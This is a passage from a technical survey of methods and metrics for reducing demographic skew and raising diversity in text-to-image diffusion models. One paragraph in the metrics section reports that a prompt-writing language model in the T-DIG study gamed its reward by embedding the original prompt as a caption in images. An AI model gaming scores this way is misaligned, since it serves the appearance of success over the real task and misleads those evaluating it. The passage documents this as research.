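
Text Embedding Steering, a method by Kim, Kim and Baik, previews each picture before assigning it a target gender. It generates the preview from the same starting noise with fewer denoising steps, and CLIP scores how male or female the preview looks. The method then ranks the previews by score and assigns "male" to the more male-looking half and "female" to the other, so most pictures that already suit a target keep their gender.

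How many changes this avoids depends on the skew. If 70 of 100 previews show men, 20 pictures have to change, compared with about 50 under a coin flip. If 97 show women, 47 have to change, so the preview hardly helps. Fixing the split at half men and half women also removes the random variation of coin flips. But the program needs the whole set in advance, as do other methods that steer a batch to a target, so the ranking doesn't help someone who wants a single picture.

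After a small first correction, the program adjusts the text embedding repeatedly between 10 and 50% of the way through denoising. At each of these steps it does the following:

1. It estimates the finished picture by solving the noise-mixing formula for the clean image: x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ.
2. CLIP compares this estimate with the target description, the opposite description and the original prompt.
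3. The program computes a loss, a number that is lower when the picture is closer to what is wanted.
4. It works out how the loss depends on the embedding and changes the embedding slightly to lower it. The next denoising step uses the new embedding.

The loss has three parts, each with its own weight:

L = λ₁ · L_attribute + λ₂ · L_prompt + λ₃ · ‖Δe‖²

L_attribute is low when the picture is much closer to the target than to its opposite, as measured by CLIP. L_prompt is one minus the picture's similarity to the original prompt, so minimising it keeps a picture of a nurse recognisable as a nurse. The last term penalises large changes Δe to the embedding. The window begins at 10% because earlier estimates are mostly noise, and ends at 50% because later changes affect only details.

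On Stable Diffusion 2.1, with six occupations and 100 pictures of each per run, the imbalance score fell from 0.85 to 0.26 for gender and from 0.63 to 0.15 for race. *LightFair*, which trains the text encoder, reached 0.33 for gender and 0.40 for race. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gender score fell from 0.73 to 0.09. CLIP steered the pictures, but FairFace classified them for scoring, so the scores don't depend on CLIP's own classifications. Nearly all of the improvement came from the repeated adjustments, since the first correction alone left the gender score at 0.81.

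The evidence on image quality is less convincing. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), fell from 259 to 226. But the real images came from FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by race, gender and age, so a more balanced set of generated images will score better even if each image looks no better. With a different prompt wording, the distance rose from 275 to 304. That comparison is doubtful too, because all six scores for the unmodified generator match those given elsewhere for Stable Diffusion 1.5, probably through a copying error.

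The method is also slow. A picture took 37.3 seconds instead of 3.2 and needed almost three times as much graphics memory. The preview accounts for only 0.7 seconds of that time and can be used without the slow part. Combining the preview with EquiSteer or Fair Diffusion would be a way to avoid unnecessary changes, with little extra computation, when generating a set of pictures.

Neither method solves entanglement. L_prompt protects the occupation, but changing gender can still alter age or clothing, which the prompt doesn't specify. EquiSteer can set several attributes at once, but it corrects only the ones someone thought to include, and some of those only partly. When gender, race, age and body type were steered together on Stable Diffusion XL, gender came within 1.2 points of an even split, but body type was still 16 points away.

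### Several people in one picture

All of these methods apply one instruction to the whole picture. For the prompt "a group of nurses", a push towards "male person" affects everyone in the scene. Half of the pictures might then show only men and the other half only women, so the set would be balanced overall but no single picture would be mixed.

Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön steer each person separately, with a method they call spatially gated steering. It works on FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which predict a direction of movement v, the velocity, where older diffusion models predict noise. With FLUX the procedure is as follows:

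1. The generator runs normally until step 4 of 21. By then its self-attention maps, which record how strongly each patch of the picture draws on every other patch, distinguish one person from another.
2. A small add-on network reads these maps and outlines each person with a mask M.
3. The program draws a group for each person at random from eight combinations of race and gender.
4. From step 4 to step 10, the generator makes an extra prediction vᵢ for each person i, with the text embedding shifted towards that person's group. The program adds the difference from the ordinary prediction, but only inside that person's mask.
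5. The remaining steps run normally.

Step 4 corresponds to

v̂ = v + λ · Σᵢ (vᵢ − v) ⊙ Mᵢ

Here ⊙ means multiplying each patch's value by the mask, which is near one on the person and near zero elsewhere. The strength λ is 4. The generator's weights stay fixed, but the add-on network required training on 1,440 generated group pictures, with outlines drawn by another program.

To measure variety within a picture, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön use a scaled entropy:

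H = −Σ_g p_g · ln p_g / ln min(n, 8)

Here n is the number of faces and p_g is the fraction of them in group g. Dividing by the largest possible entropy makes H range from 0, when everyone belongs to the same group, to 1, when the faces are as varied as their number allows. With two people, H can only be 0 or 1. With three, it is 1 if all belong to different groups and 0.58 if two share a group.

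They generated 4,500 pictures of two to four people with each method on each generator, using prompts for 30 occupations. The table gives the average H. Embedding Arithmetic is an earlier method that shifts the text embedding for the whole picture.

| Method | FLUX.1-Dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.524 | 0.549 |
| Embedding Arithmetic | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| Spatially gated steering | 0.794 | 0.832 |

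A method that draws each person's group independently can't realistically average 1, because two people will sometimes get the same group. If every draw succeeded, the average for equal numbers of pictures with two, three and four people would be about 0.85. Spatially gated steering comes close to that limit. In a study, 65 participants judged its pictures more diverse than the unmodified ones in 88.5% of comparisons and were about evenly divided on which matched the prompt better.

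The shares over the whole set improved less. On FLUX, the more common gender still made up about 75% of all faces, down from 80%. For race, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön report how far the group furthest from an equal share deviates from it, on a scale from 0 to 1. This deviation fell from 0.748 to 0.299, while Embedding Arithmetic reached 0.079. A value of 0.299 is hard to interpret because, with four groups, it could mean that one makes up 47% of the faces or that one makes up less than 3%. Faces can therefore vary a lot within each picture while the whole set remains considerably skewed, so an audit of group scenes has to report both the variety and the skew.

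Each person adds six runs of the network, so a FLUX picture of three people took 14.6 seconds instead of 7.8. The masks become less reliable with four or more people, especially when they overlap. The method also changes attributes that the prompt specifies, such as the genders in "four male doctors". EquiSteer's gate could prevent that, but it makes one decision for the whole picture. Neither method can yet handle a prompt such as "a male doctor and a nurse", which needs a separate decision for each person.

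## Measuring diversity, realism and consistency

Diversity and group shares need separate measures because a set of images can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a generator returns ten portraits for the prompt "a CEO", and they show ten men of different ages and builds in different clothes and rooms. The set is diverse, but it contains no women, so it is far from a target of half women and half men. If the set is instead five copies of one picture of a man and five copies of one picture of a woman, the fairness discrepancy is zero, but the user has only two pictures to choose from. Realism also needs its own measure because a correction can distort faces, and consistency needs one because the corrected picture may no longer show a CEO.

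### Average distance between images

A simple way to measure diversity is to average the distance between every two images in a set:

D = Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ) / (N² − N), summed over all i ≠ j

N is the number of images and d is the distance between images xᵢ and xⱼ. *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models* (Astolfi, Careil and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula with similarity in place of distance, so in that version a lower value means more diversity.

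Pixels are a poor basis for d, because moving a face slightly to the left changes nearly all of them. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares the features that a trained network computes from each image. DreamSim does the same with several newer networks, including CLIP. According to *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026), LPIPS was trained on human judgements of low-level distortions, and DreamSim on human judgements of synthetic images with higher-level differences.

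Both measures give one overall distance, so changing the wallpaper behind the same man can raise the diversity score. Averaging can also hide duplicates. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) compared programs that generate molecules. One program ranked among the most diverse by average distance because most pairs of its molecules were unlike each other, although it also produced clusters of exact copies. It ranked last on their own measure.

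### Working out a Vendi Score

The Vendi Score estimates how many effectively different images a set contains. It takes four steps:

1. Choose a similarity function that gives 1 for identical images and 0 for completely dissimilar ones. It is often the cosine similarity between image features.
2. Enter the similarity of every pair in a table K with n rows and n columns.
3. Divide K by n and compute its eigenvalues λ. These are never negative and add up to 1. Roughly, each one is the weight of one independent pattern in the set.
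4. Take the exponential of their entropy: VS = exp(−Σ λ · ln λ).

The table gives the result for four sets of ten images, along with the average distance, where d is one minus the similarity.

| Set | Eigenvalues above zero | Vendi Score | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of one image | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nine copies of one image and a dissimilar one | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.38 | 0.20 |
| Five copies each of two dissimilar images | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 0.56 |
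| Ten fully dissimilar images | 0.1, ten times | 10 | 1 |

For the 9:1 split, the entropy is −0.9 · ln 0.9 − 0.1 · ln 0.1 ≈ 0.325, so the Vendi Score is e^0.325 ≈ 1.38. Going from two different images to ten multiplies the Vendi Score by five but less than doubles the average distance.

Real portraits always resemble each other to some degree. If every pair of the ten portraits of men had a similarity of 0.5, their Vendi Score would be about 5.3. The set with no women would therefore still score well above the balanced set of copies, which scores 2.

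The Vendi Score can't exceed the number of images, so only sets of the same size are comparable. It also doesn't measure image quality. Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can score high, and recommend using the score together with a measure of quality.

### When the Vendi Score follows group balance

In the table, moving from a 9:1 split to an even one raises the score from 1.38 to 2. The increase is this large because the two images have a similarity of zero. If the features mostly record pose, lighting and background, a man and a woman photographed in the same office may have a similarity of 0.9. The score would then rise only from 1.09 to 1.22, and a change of background could easily have a larger effect.

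Friedman and Dieng show that the choice of features affects which differences between images a diversity measure captures. With features from Inception, a network trained to classify objects, the main differences in a set of cat pictures corresponded to breeds. With raw pixels, they corresponded to brightness and colour. Friedman and Dieng didn't choose either set of features with gender or skin tone in mind.

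Even perfect separation doesn't guarantee that the score rises with balance. If images from different groups have zero similarity, the score for the whole set is

VS = exp(H) · VS₁^p₁ · VS₂^p₂

H is the entropy of the group shares p₁ and p₂, and VS₁ and VS₂ are the scores within each group. Suppose the men have eight effectively different looks (VS₁ = 8) and the women only two (VS₂ = 2). A set with 90% men scores 1.38 · 8^0.9 · 2^0.1 ≈ 9.6, while an even split scores 2 · 8^0.5 · 2^0.5 = 8. Balancing the groups lowers the score because it replaces varied pictures with repetitive ones. This could happen in practice, since Mucher and colleagues found that images classified as Black resembled one another more closely than those of other groups did.

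Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 diversity measures on simulated points and Wikipedia sentences. They varied one property at a time: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how far apart the categories were. Average distance did worse than the Vendi Score on all three. No measure responded to one property alone, so a higher score doesn't by itself show better balance. The tests didn't include images, but the same difficulty should arise with images because the measures work on lists of numbers.

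A similarity function can also use labels, assigning 1 to two people in the same group and 0 otherwise. The Vendi Score then equals the effective number of groups and tracks the balance between groups exactly. But this requires an attribute classifier, whose errors carry over into the score.

### Precision, recall and FID

Measures of realism usually need a reference set of real photographs. Precision measures realism as the fraction of generated images that fall within the region of feature space occupied by the real ones. Recall measures how much of the real variety the generator covers, as the fraction of real images that fall within the region occupied by the generated ones. A common way to estimate each region is to draw a ball around each image that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour.

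Recall does not measure how often the generator produces each kind of image, so a few women among thousands of generated firefighters may be enough to cover the real photographs of women. Recall can also miss repetition. On pictures of bedrooms, Friedman and Dieng reported better precision (0.66) and recall (0.51) for the diffusion model ADM than for StyleGAN2 (0.59 and 0.48), but a lower Vendi Score (7.97 against 8.76). They suggest that near-duplicates could explain a similar pattern in pictures of cats.

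The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) combines realism and diversity in one number. A program computes Inception features for both sets of images, fits a bell-shaped distribution to each, and measures how far apart the two are:

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

The μ's are the average features of the real and generated images, and the Σ's are matrices that describe how the features vary together. Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. A poor FID may come from blurred faces, too little variety or a different mix of subjects, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

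### How the reference set decides the verdict

Suppose the images have only one feature, which is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. The formula then reduces to (μᵣ − μ_g)² + (σᵣ − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. If 90% of the reference photographs show men, their mean is 0.9 and their standard deviation is 0.3. A balanced generator has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so its distance is 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20. A generator that draws 90% men has a distance of zero, the best possible score. If the reference photographs were balanced instead, the balanced generator would score zero and the other would score 0.20.

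Precision has the same weakness. If the reference photographs include hardly any women firefighters, a lifelike picture of one may fall outside the real region and count as unrealistic.

Some studies, including Kim, Kim and Baik's, therefore score images against a balanced set. The score can then improve because the images are more balanced, even if they are no more realistic. To isolate realism, one could resample the photographs so that their group shares match those of the generated images, or compute FID separately for each group. Computing it separately requires many images per group, because small samples inflate FID.

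Photographs may also be a poor standard for variety. In *GRADE*, Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) point out that reference sets typically resemble the training data, which might not be diverse. They measured how far the attributes of generated objects, such as the shape of cookies, differed from those in training images. Across three Stable Diffusion releases, this distance had a correlation of between 0 and 0.12 with FID and between −0.15 and −0.20 with recall. They interpret the negative correlation as disagreement, but it indicates weak agreement, because a smaller distance and a higher recall are both good results. Either way, FID and recall reveal very little about attributes like these.

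### Consistency with the prompt

CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt by comparing CLIP's two lists of numbers, one for the image x and one for the text t:

CLIPScore = 100 · cos(E_image(x), E_text(t))

CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well a picture matches its prompt, needs no reference photographs. But you can't tell from a low score whether, for example, a requested helmet is missing or the background is wrong. CLIP's associations also affect the score. *LightFair* found that CLIP places "CEO" closer to pictures of men, so replacing half the men with women could lower the CLIPScore even if every picture clearly shows a CEO.

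*RA-ClipScore* (Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2026) adapts CLIPScore to single attributes. It compares parts of an image with the prompts "This is a photo of [attribute]" and "This is a photo without [attribute]", so one image can score high on several attributes. An earlier variant first subtracts the average of all the attributes' text embeddings. Lu and colleagues prove that with only two attributes, such as "man" and "woman", this variant's two scores are exact opposites, so a picture of a couple could not score high on both. They compare their own scores for generated images with those for the training images, attribute by attribute. A generator that faithfully reproduces a skew in its training data does well on this comparison.

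Question-answering scores are easier to interpret. In the Davidsonian Scene Graph score, which Astolfi and colleagues use, a language model turns the prompt into questions. "A firefighter holding a red helmet" might yield "Is there a firefighter?", "Is there a helmet?" and "Is the helmet red?" A vision-language model answers them for each image, and the score is the fraction of answers that fit the prompt. VQAScore uses a single question, whether the image shows what the prompt describes, and takes the model's probability of answering "Yes". Neither score measures diversity, since ten copies of one correct image would get full marks on both.

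These scores can be gamed. In *T-DIG*, Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write varied prompts for a fixed image generator. When they rewarded only diversity, the diversity score rose from 0.333 to 0.617, but VQAScore fell from 0.865 to 0.228 because the images no longer followed the original prompt. After they added penalties for low VQAScore and long prompts, the language model began writing prompts that included the original prompt as a caption inside the picture. VQAScore recovered to 0.845, but a separate score that predicts human preferences fell from 12.34 to 11.38, so they had to add another penalty.

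### One prompt or a whole dataset

A generator that always draws the same dog for "a dog" and the same car for "a car" still produces a varied collection across thousands of prompts. It may score as diverse on a dataset-wide measure, even though a user who asks for ten dogs gets the same dog ten times. Astolfi and colleagues therefore measure diversity both within a prompt and over the dataset. For the first, they generate ten images for each of 5,000 captions and average the scores. For the second, they generate one image for each of 30,000 captions and compute recall.

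Corrections for skew mostly concern variation within a prompt, since that is where a generator chooses what the user left open.

A generator's images can be much less diverse within a single prompt than across several prompts. Rassin and colleagues scored 12 generators on 100 everyday concepts. For each concept, a language model wrote three ordinary prompts and three odd ones, such as "a cookie in a volcano crater", and each generator made 100 images per prompt. GPT-4o then answered questions about attributes of the images, such as shape and colour. The diversity score is the entropy of those answers, scaled from 0 to 1. The newer generator FLUX.1-dev scored 0.47 with the six prompts pooled and 0.32 within single prompts, while Stable Diffusion 1.1 scored 0.64 and 0.54.

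### Measuring one attribute at a time

Scores like these are easier to act on than a general measure of spread. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.22 for "a princess at a children's party" because the princess was consistently white and wore a dress and tiara. In a check by Rassin and colleagues on 1,000 images, GPT-4o's answers matched the majority of three human annotators 90.2% of the time.

Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDiv*, applied a similar method to 160,000 images of ten everyday things, such as houses and cars, in 16 countries. Their score is the effective number of answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

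(exp(H) − 1) / (A − 1)

H is the entropy of the answers and A is the number of possible answers. A 90/10 split between two answers scores 0.38 here and 0.47 on the scale used by Rassin and colleagues, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

In images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, 99% of Egyptian houses were made of stone and 88% of British houses were made of brick. Across the four generators tested, 77% of pictures of cars in Nigeria showed a dirt or gravel road, while 85% of those in the United States showed a paved road. The vision-language model that produced these counts agreed with the majority of human annotators on 86% of 240 test questions. Basu and colleagues also had it rate how wealthy each scene looked, and its ratings correlated at 0.76 with those of people from the countries shown.

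Both methods treat equal shares as the ideal, so they measure representation as much as diversity. Equal shares may not suit the subject. For example, a set of cookie images would need as many square cookies as round ones to get a perfect score. Basu and colleagues knowingly accept equal shares for wealth because they want a country's pictures to span the full range from poverty to luxury.

A low diversity score can mean that a generator cannot produce an attribute or that it seldom does so unprompted. *DIMCIM* (2025) measures the two separately. As the generators it tested grew from 1.5 to 8.1 billion parameters, they became better at producing attributes on request but less varied by default.

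### Do the measures agree with people?

People are poor judges of diversity unless told what to look for. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) showed annotators two sets of images whose correct ranking was known in advance, and asked which was more diverse. With four images per set, the annotators were right 30.0% of the time when the question named no attribute and 82.5% when it did. With eight images, naming the attribute raised accuracy from 26.7% to only 53.3%, but accuracy reached 77.9% when annotators first counted the different values in each set. These figures come from only ten pairs of concepts and attributes, but the effect of naming the attribute is large.

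Albuquerque and colleagues then used the counting method to compare five generators, collecting 24,591 annotations. With well-chosen features, the Vendi Score matched the annotators' choice of the more diverse set about 65% of the time. Ties were excluded, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Accuracy rose to about 80% in the roughly one quarter of comparisons where the annotators' counts for the two sets differed by more than four. The Vendi Score is therefore reasonable for detecting large differences but unreliable for small ones. Features from encoders that received the attribute's name did no better than features from the image alone.

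Wang and colleagues built TPIPS, an image similarity measure that takes the name of the aspect to compare as an input. They collected about a million human judgements on 24,342 groups of three images. For each group, people picked the odd one out several times, each time by a different aspect, such as colour, pose or lighting. Two people agreed 67.5% of the time on average, compared with 33.3% for guessing. LPIPS agreed with people 46.2% of the time and DreamSim 50.5%, since neither can take the aspect into account. TPIPS, a vision-language model fine-tuned on the judgements, came within 2.8 percentage points of the human level. It still confuses aspects to some degree. When prompted to compare only the number of objects, it rated a pair of ducks as more similar to another pair of ducks than to pairs of other objects.

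Khanuja and colleagues used Vendi Scores computed from TPIPS features to compare T-DIG, their prompt-writing method, with CADS, which adds noise to the text embedding. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, CADS produced more spread as measured by DreamSim (0.520 against 0.473, on a scale from 0 to 1), but less along the aspect the user had asked to vary, as measured by TPIPS (0.284 against 0.357). Human raters, who knew the requested aspect, gave T-DIG's image sets average diversity scores of 7.4 to 8.3 out of 10 on four generators, and gave CADS's sets 3.9 to 5.1. These ratings matter because T-DIG's language model was trained to raise the TPIPS score, so that score is weak evidence of its success.

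For the copied CEOs, a measure based on faces would be more useful than general image features. *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) asked 25 people which of two group pictures had less similar faces. Across 22 pairs, their choices had a 0.91 correlation with the average similarity computed by a face-recognition network. Every pair compared ordinary FLUX output with output from a method designed to make faces differ, so the test probably included few pairs that were hard to judge.

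### What users mean by variety

Users also think of variety in terms of particular attributes. For *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation*, Michelessa, Hurter and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight people, most with a background in design, and watched them search for visual ideas with a basic image generator. Five mentioned style, five mentioned colour and three mentioned the background. Six considered a set of images diverse when it covered a wide range of values for the attributes they cared about.

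Michelessa and colleagues used these findings to build Varif.ai, a tool that lets users check variety by counting. A user who has generated ten pictures of doctors can add the attribute "ethnicity". A language model suggests values for it, a vision-language model labels each picture, and a histogram shows how many pictures have each value. The user can drag the bars to new heights or press a button that makes them equal. The program then rewrites the prompts for the next set to match the new shares.

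One participant, who was designing a scene around a manhole, wanted an uneven distribution, with the manhole in the centre of most pictures and in a corner of a few. That set would get a lower entropy score than an evenly divided one, although it is exactly what the participant asked for.

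## Spreading images apart without naming an attribute: Diverse Diffusion

Varif.ai, FairT2I and Fair Diffusion can balance an attribute only after a person or a language model names it. Other methods make the images in a batch differ from one another, in the hope that groups the generator rarely shows will appear without anyone naming them. Corso, Xu and colleagues (2023) hope in *Particle Guidance* that their method will help ensure fair representation, and Jalali, Lei and colleagues (2025) write in *SPARKE* that diversity plays a critical role in fairness.

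For example, suppose a generator makes two pictures of firefighters, and each has a 10% chance of showing a woman. If the pictures are independent, 81% of pairs show two men, 18% show a man and a woman, and 1% show two women. Now suppose a program halves the odds of same-gender pairs relative to mixed ones. The three outcomes then occur in the ratio 40.5 to 18 to 0.5, and the share of women rises from 10% to 16%. If the program rules out same-gender pairs, the share is 50%. But if the program only makes the backgrounds differ, and background has nothing to do with gender, the share stays at 10%.

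### Two premises

Spreading images apart can bring in rare groups only if those groups lie far from common ones in the space where the program measures distance, and if the generator can produce them from a neutral prompt.

Whether images of rare groups lie far from the rest depends on the space in which distance is measured. Korada, Lolla and Biswas (2025), in *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, generated 2,000 faces with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and recorded the activations in the middle of the denoising network. They sorted these activations into two clusters, which did not match the gender labels that CLIP gave the finished pictures. In CLIP's feature space the faces did separate by gender, but faces of different races and ages remained mixed. So a program that spreads images apart in CLIP's space has some chance of changing the gender balance, and a smaller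 chance of changing the balance of race or age.

The evidence about the starting noise is discouraging. Gerych and colleagues tried to edit age by finding flat boundaries in the noise of a face generator, but this made the balance worse. Two starting noises can be far apart and still both produce images of young men.

The second premise holds for many groups, since generators usually draw a woman or an elderly person when the prompt asks for one, but it is harder to satisfy with a neutral prompt. Gaintseva and colleagues found that only 0.7% of the nurses Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated were men. At that rate, about half of all sets of 100 starting noises contain at least one that leads to a male nurse. Even when a set does, a program that looks only at distances between noises cannot tell which noise to keep.

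### How Diverse Diffusion selects starting noises

Zameshina, Teytaud and Najman (2023), in *Diverse Diffusion*, select starting noises that are far apart and leave everything else in Stable Diffusion unchanged. Their preferred version works as follows:

1. Draw a random starting noise, a grid of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers.
2. Average the numbers in each 8 × 8 block, which leaves 4 × 8 × 8 = 256 numbers.
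3. Measure the distance between these 256 numbers and those of every noise already accepted. If any distance is below 3.1, discard the new noise and draw another.
4. When the batch is full, generate the images in the usual way.

Diverse Diffusion also tests the method without averaging, using a minimum distance of 182 or 183. Another variant draws a fixed number of candidates (100 or 10,000) for each image and keeps the one farthest from its nearest neighbour in the batch.

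Without averaging, the thresholds have very little effect. Two independent noises of 16,384 numbers are typically about √(2 · 16,384) ≈ 181 apart, with a standard deviation of only about 1. A minimum of 182 is half a percent higher, and about one random pair in six meets it. After averaging, the typical distance is 2.83, so a minimum of 3.1 is about 10% higher, and only about one pair in 70 meets it. Averaging also removes fine grain and keeps broad differences between regions of the noise, which probably affect colour and layout more than they affect who is in the picture.

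The method needs no extra runs of the denoising network, and Zameshina and colleagues call its overhead negligible. But the search slows down as the batch grows, because each new noise sample has to be far enough from all the others. For more than 50 images, they recommend the variant with a fixed number of candidates.

### Results on colour and LPIPS

To test colour variety, Zameshina and colleagues used 12 short prompts, such as "rose", "car" and "face", and made at least 2,500 batches of each size for each version. They counted an image as red if its average red value exceeded both its average green and average blue values by a chosen factor, and defined green and blue images likewise. With a factor of 1.1, batches containing all three kinds became more than 2.5 times as common in some tests. The gains were largest where such batches had been rare. This is fairly good evidence that selecting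 noises can increase colour variety.

The results on LPIPS are much harder to use. A higher LPIPS normally means that two images differ more, but Zameshina and colleagues state the opposite and count a fall from 0.354 to 0.294 as an improvement. On the normal reading, their method made the images more alike. Elsewhere they contradict their own rule by treating prompts with a low LPIPS as the ones that lacked diversity. Without the underlying images, these scores aren't evidence for or against the method.

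### Counting batches is not counting people

The Diverse Diffusion paper tested gender and ethnicity with six portrait prompts, such as "a passport-style photograph of a person's face", and generated at least 900 batches of 50 images with each version. DeepFace sorted the faces into two genders and four ethnic groups: Black, Asian, Hispanic, and White or Middle Eastern. The paper then counted the batches that contained at least one face from each combination of gender and ethnicity.

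Every combination that had appeared in fewer than 60% of batches became more common, by a factor of up to 2.4. But Zameshina and colleagues report some worse results for Hispanic people. They give these results little weight because software often misjudges ethnicity from a face, and they focus on the improvement for Black people.

The factor of 2.4 describes batches, and the change in group share can be tiny. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, give the formula that connects the two. If a group has share q and the images are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in a batch of M images is

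1 − (1 − q)ᴹ

A group that makes up 0.2% of images appears in about 10% of batches of 50. If it later appears in 24% of batches, 2.4 times as many, its share of images has risen only to about 0.5%.

The number of batches that include a group can rise even when the group's share of all images stays the same. If images are generated independently, a group with a 2% share appears in 64% of batches of 50, because some batches contain two or three of its members and others none. If a program spread them out so that each batch contained exactly one, the group would appear in every batch and still make up 2% of the images. This could happen with Diverse Diffusion, which is designed to make the images within each batch more varied.

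Classifier errors matter more here than in an ordinary count, because one misclassified face in 50 is enough for a batch to count as including a combination. If DeepFace wrongly assigned 1% of faces to a combination that never occurred, about 40% of batches would seem to include it. DeepFace could also make more mistakes on more unusual pictures. The experiment produced at least 45,000 portraits per version, enough to measure group shares directly, but Zameshina and colleagues reported only the batch counts.

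### Particle guidance: images that repel one another

Diverse Diffusion acts once, before denoising begins. Particle guidance acts at every step and treats the images in a batch as particles that push each other away. Corso and colleagues add a repelling term to the score ∇ log pₜ(xᵢ), the direction that makes image xᵢ more probable:

direction for xᵢ = ∇ log pₜ(xᵢ) − αₜ · ∇ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The function k measures the similarity between two images, and αₜ sets the strength of the push. Diverse Diffusion uses a bell-shaped function of distance for k, of the form exp(−distance²/h), where h sets how far the push reaches. With h = 1, two images 0.5 apart push each other with a force of 0.78, while two images 3 apart push with a force below 0.001. The push fades once the images differ enough in any respect, so images of ten male firefighters in ten very different scenes may hardly repel one another.

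Corso and colleagues tested batches of four images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, using captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Their images were usually less similar to one another than ordinarily generated images that matched the captions equally well. Repulsion worked better when k compared features from DINO, an image-recognition network, than when it compared the compressed images directly. However, the similarity score also came from DINO, which favours the version using DINO features. The researchers did not measure group shares in the image experiments.

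They also describe a trained version that leaves each image's own probabilities unchanged, which is useful in some scientific work. This version could not correct a skew, because if every image has a 3% chance of showing a woman, the expected share of women is 3% however the images are coordinated. Coordination can only change how the women are distributed across batches. The ordinary version alters each image's probabilities, so it could raise the share of a rare group, but its formula doesn't specify which group or by how much.

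Strong repulsion also pushes images away from what the model learned and produces visible flaws, as Vinograd, Achituve and Fetaya (2026) point out in *Diverse Sampling in Diffusion Models with Divergence-Free Particle Guidance*. Their method, EDDY, starts from deliberately dissimilar noises and then lets the images interact in a way designed to avoid this distortion. On FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.2-klein and Stable Diffusion XL, it produced better images and followed the prompt better than earlier particle methods at the same level of diversity. However, the more closely a method preserves each image's probabilities, the less it can change group shares.

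### CADS: a blurred prompt at the start

Condition annealing weakens the prompt early on, when the coarse layout forms, and restores it later. Sadat, Buhmann and colleagues (2023), in *CADS*, replace the text embedding y at each step with

ŷ = √γ(t) · y + s · √(1 − γ(t)) · n

Here n is fresh random noise and s sets its strength. Time t runs from 1 at the start of denoising to 0 at the end. The schedule γ(t) is 0 until t falls to τ₂, then rises linearly to 1 at τ₁. With τ₂ = 0.9, τ₁ = 0.6 and s = 0.25, the network at first receives only noise in place of the prompt. At t = 0.75 it receives 0.71 · y + 0.18 · n, and from t = 0.6 onwards it receives the full prompt. The program usually also rescales ŷ to match the average and spread of y.

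With Stable Diffusion at a guidance scale of 9, CADS raised the Vendi Score, the effective number of different images, from 4.80 to 6.41. Recall rose from 0.25 to 0.37, precision fell from 0.67 to 0.63, and the images matched the prompt as well as before. The random noise seems to matter, since lowering the guidance scale early on without adding noise did less. In a test with a model that generates images of named object classes, lowering the scale alone raised recall from 0.32 to 0.39, while CADS raised it to 0.62.

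CADS could plausibly reduce some skews. If the word "firefighter" makes men more likely, hiding the word while the figure takes shape should weaken that effect. The group shares would then move towards those the model produces without a clear prompt, which may also be skewed. Sadat and colleagues did not measure group shares in their main experiments, so it is unknown whether this happens.

### SPARKE and a method for flow models

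Particle guidance compares all images in a batch, even if their prompts have nothing in common. SPARKE compares each new image with earlier ones and gives more weight to those with similar prompts. It lowers the quantity

L ∝ Σᵢⱼ [k_Z(zᵢ, zⱼ) · k_Y(yᵢ, yⱼ)]²

where k_Z is the similarity between two compressed images, z, and k_Y is the similarity between their prompts, y. After each denoising step, the program changes the new image zₙ slightly:

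zₙ ← zₙ − η · ∇L

η sets the size of the change. Squaring the similarity gives an earlier image a weight of 0.81 if its prompt has a similarity of 0.9, but only 0.04 if the similarity is 0.2. A new picture of a nurse therefore moves away from earlier pictures of nurses, while earlier pictures of cars have little effect on it. The computation for each new image grows only in proportion to the number of earlier ones, so SPARKE can handle thousands of images.

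Jalali and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 10,000 captions. The average similarity between images with related prompts fell from 80.4 to 75.7 on a scale of 100, while CLIPScore, which measures how well images match their prompts, fell only from 31.20 to 30.96. CADS had a similarity of 79.4 and a CLIPScore of 29.89. The introduction makes a link with fairness, but the main results don't include group shares.

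Another of their tests shows how much the choice of space matters. They steered images by Vendi Score, once with CLIP features and once with the compressed images. Steering with CLIP features scored higher when diversity was measured with CLIP features (5.34 against 4.42), but much lower when it was measured with DINOv2 features (13.33 against 25.22). Neither set of features measures whether the groups became more balanced.

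For flow models such as FLUX, which predict a velocity instead of noise, Bhat, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Settle at the Mode!*, spread out the network's internal features. During the early steps they take the features hᵢ of each image i after the second of FLUX's 57 blocks and lower

G = log average over i, j of exp(sim(hᵢ, hⱼ)/τ)

Here sim is cosine similarity and τ controls how strongly the most similar pairs count. Thirty small adjustments push the features apart. The program then runs the adjusted features h̃ through the same block again, which gives ĥ, and passes on a mixture:

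h′ = 0.4 · ĥ + 0.6 · h̃

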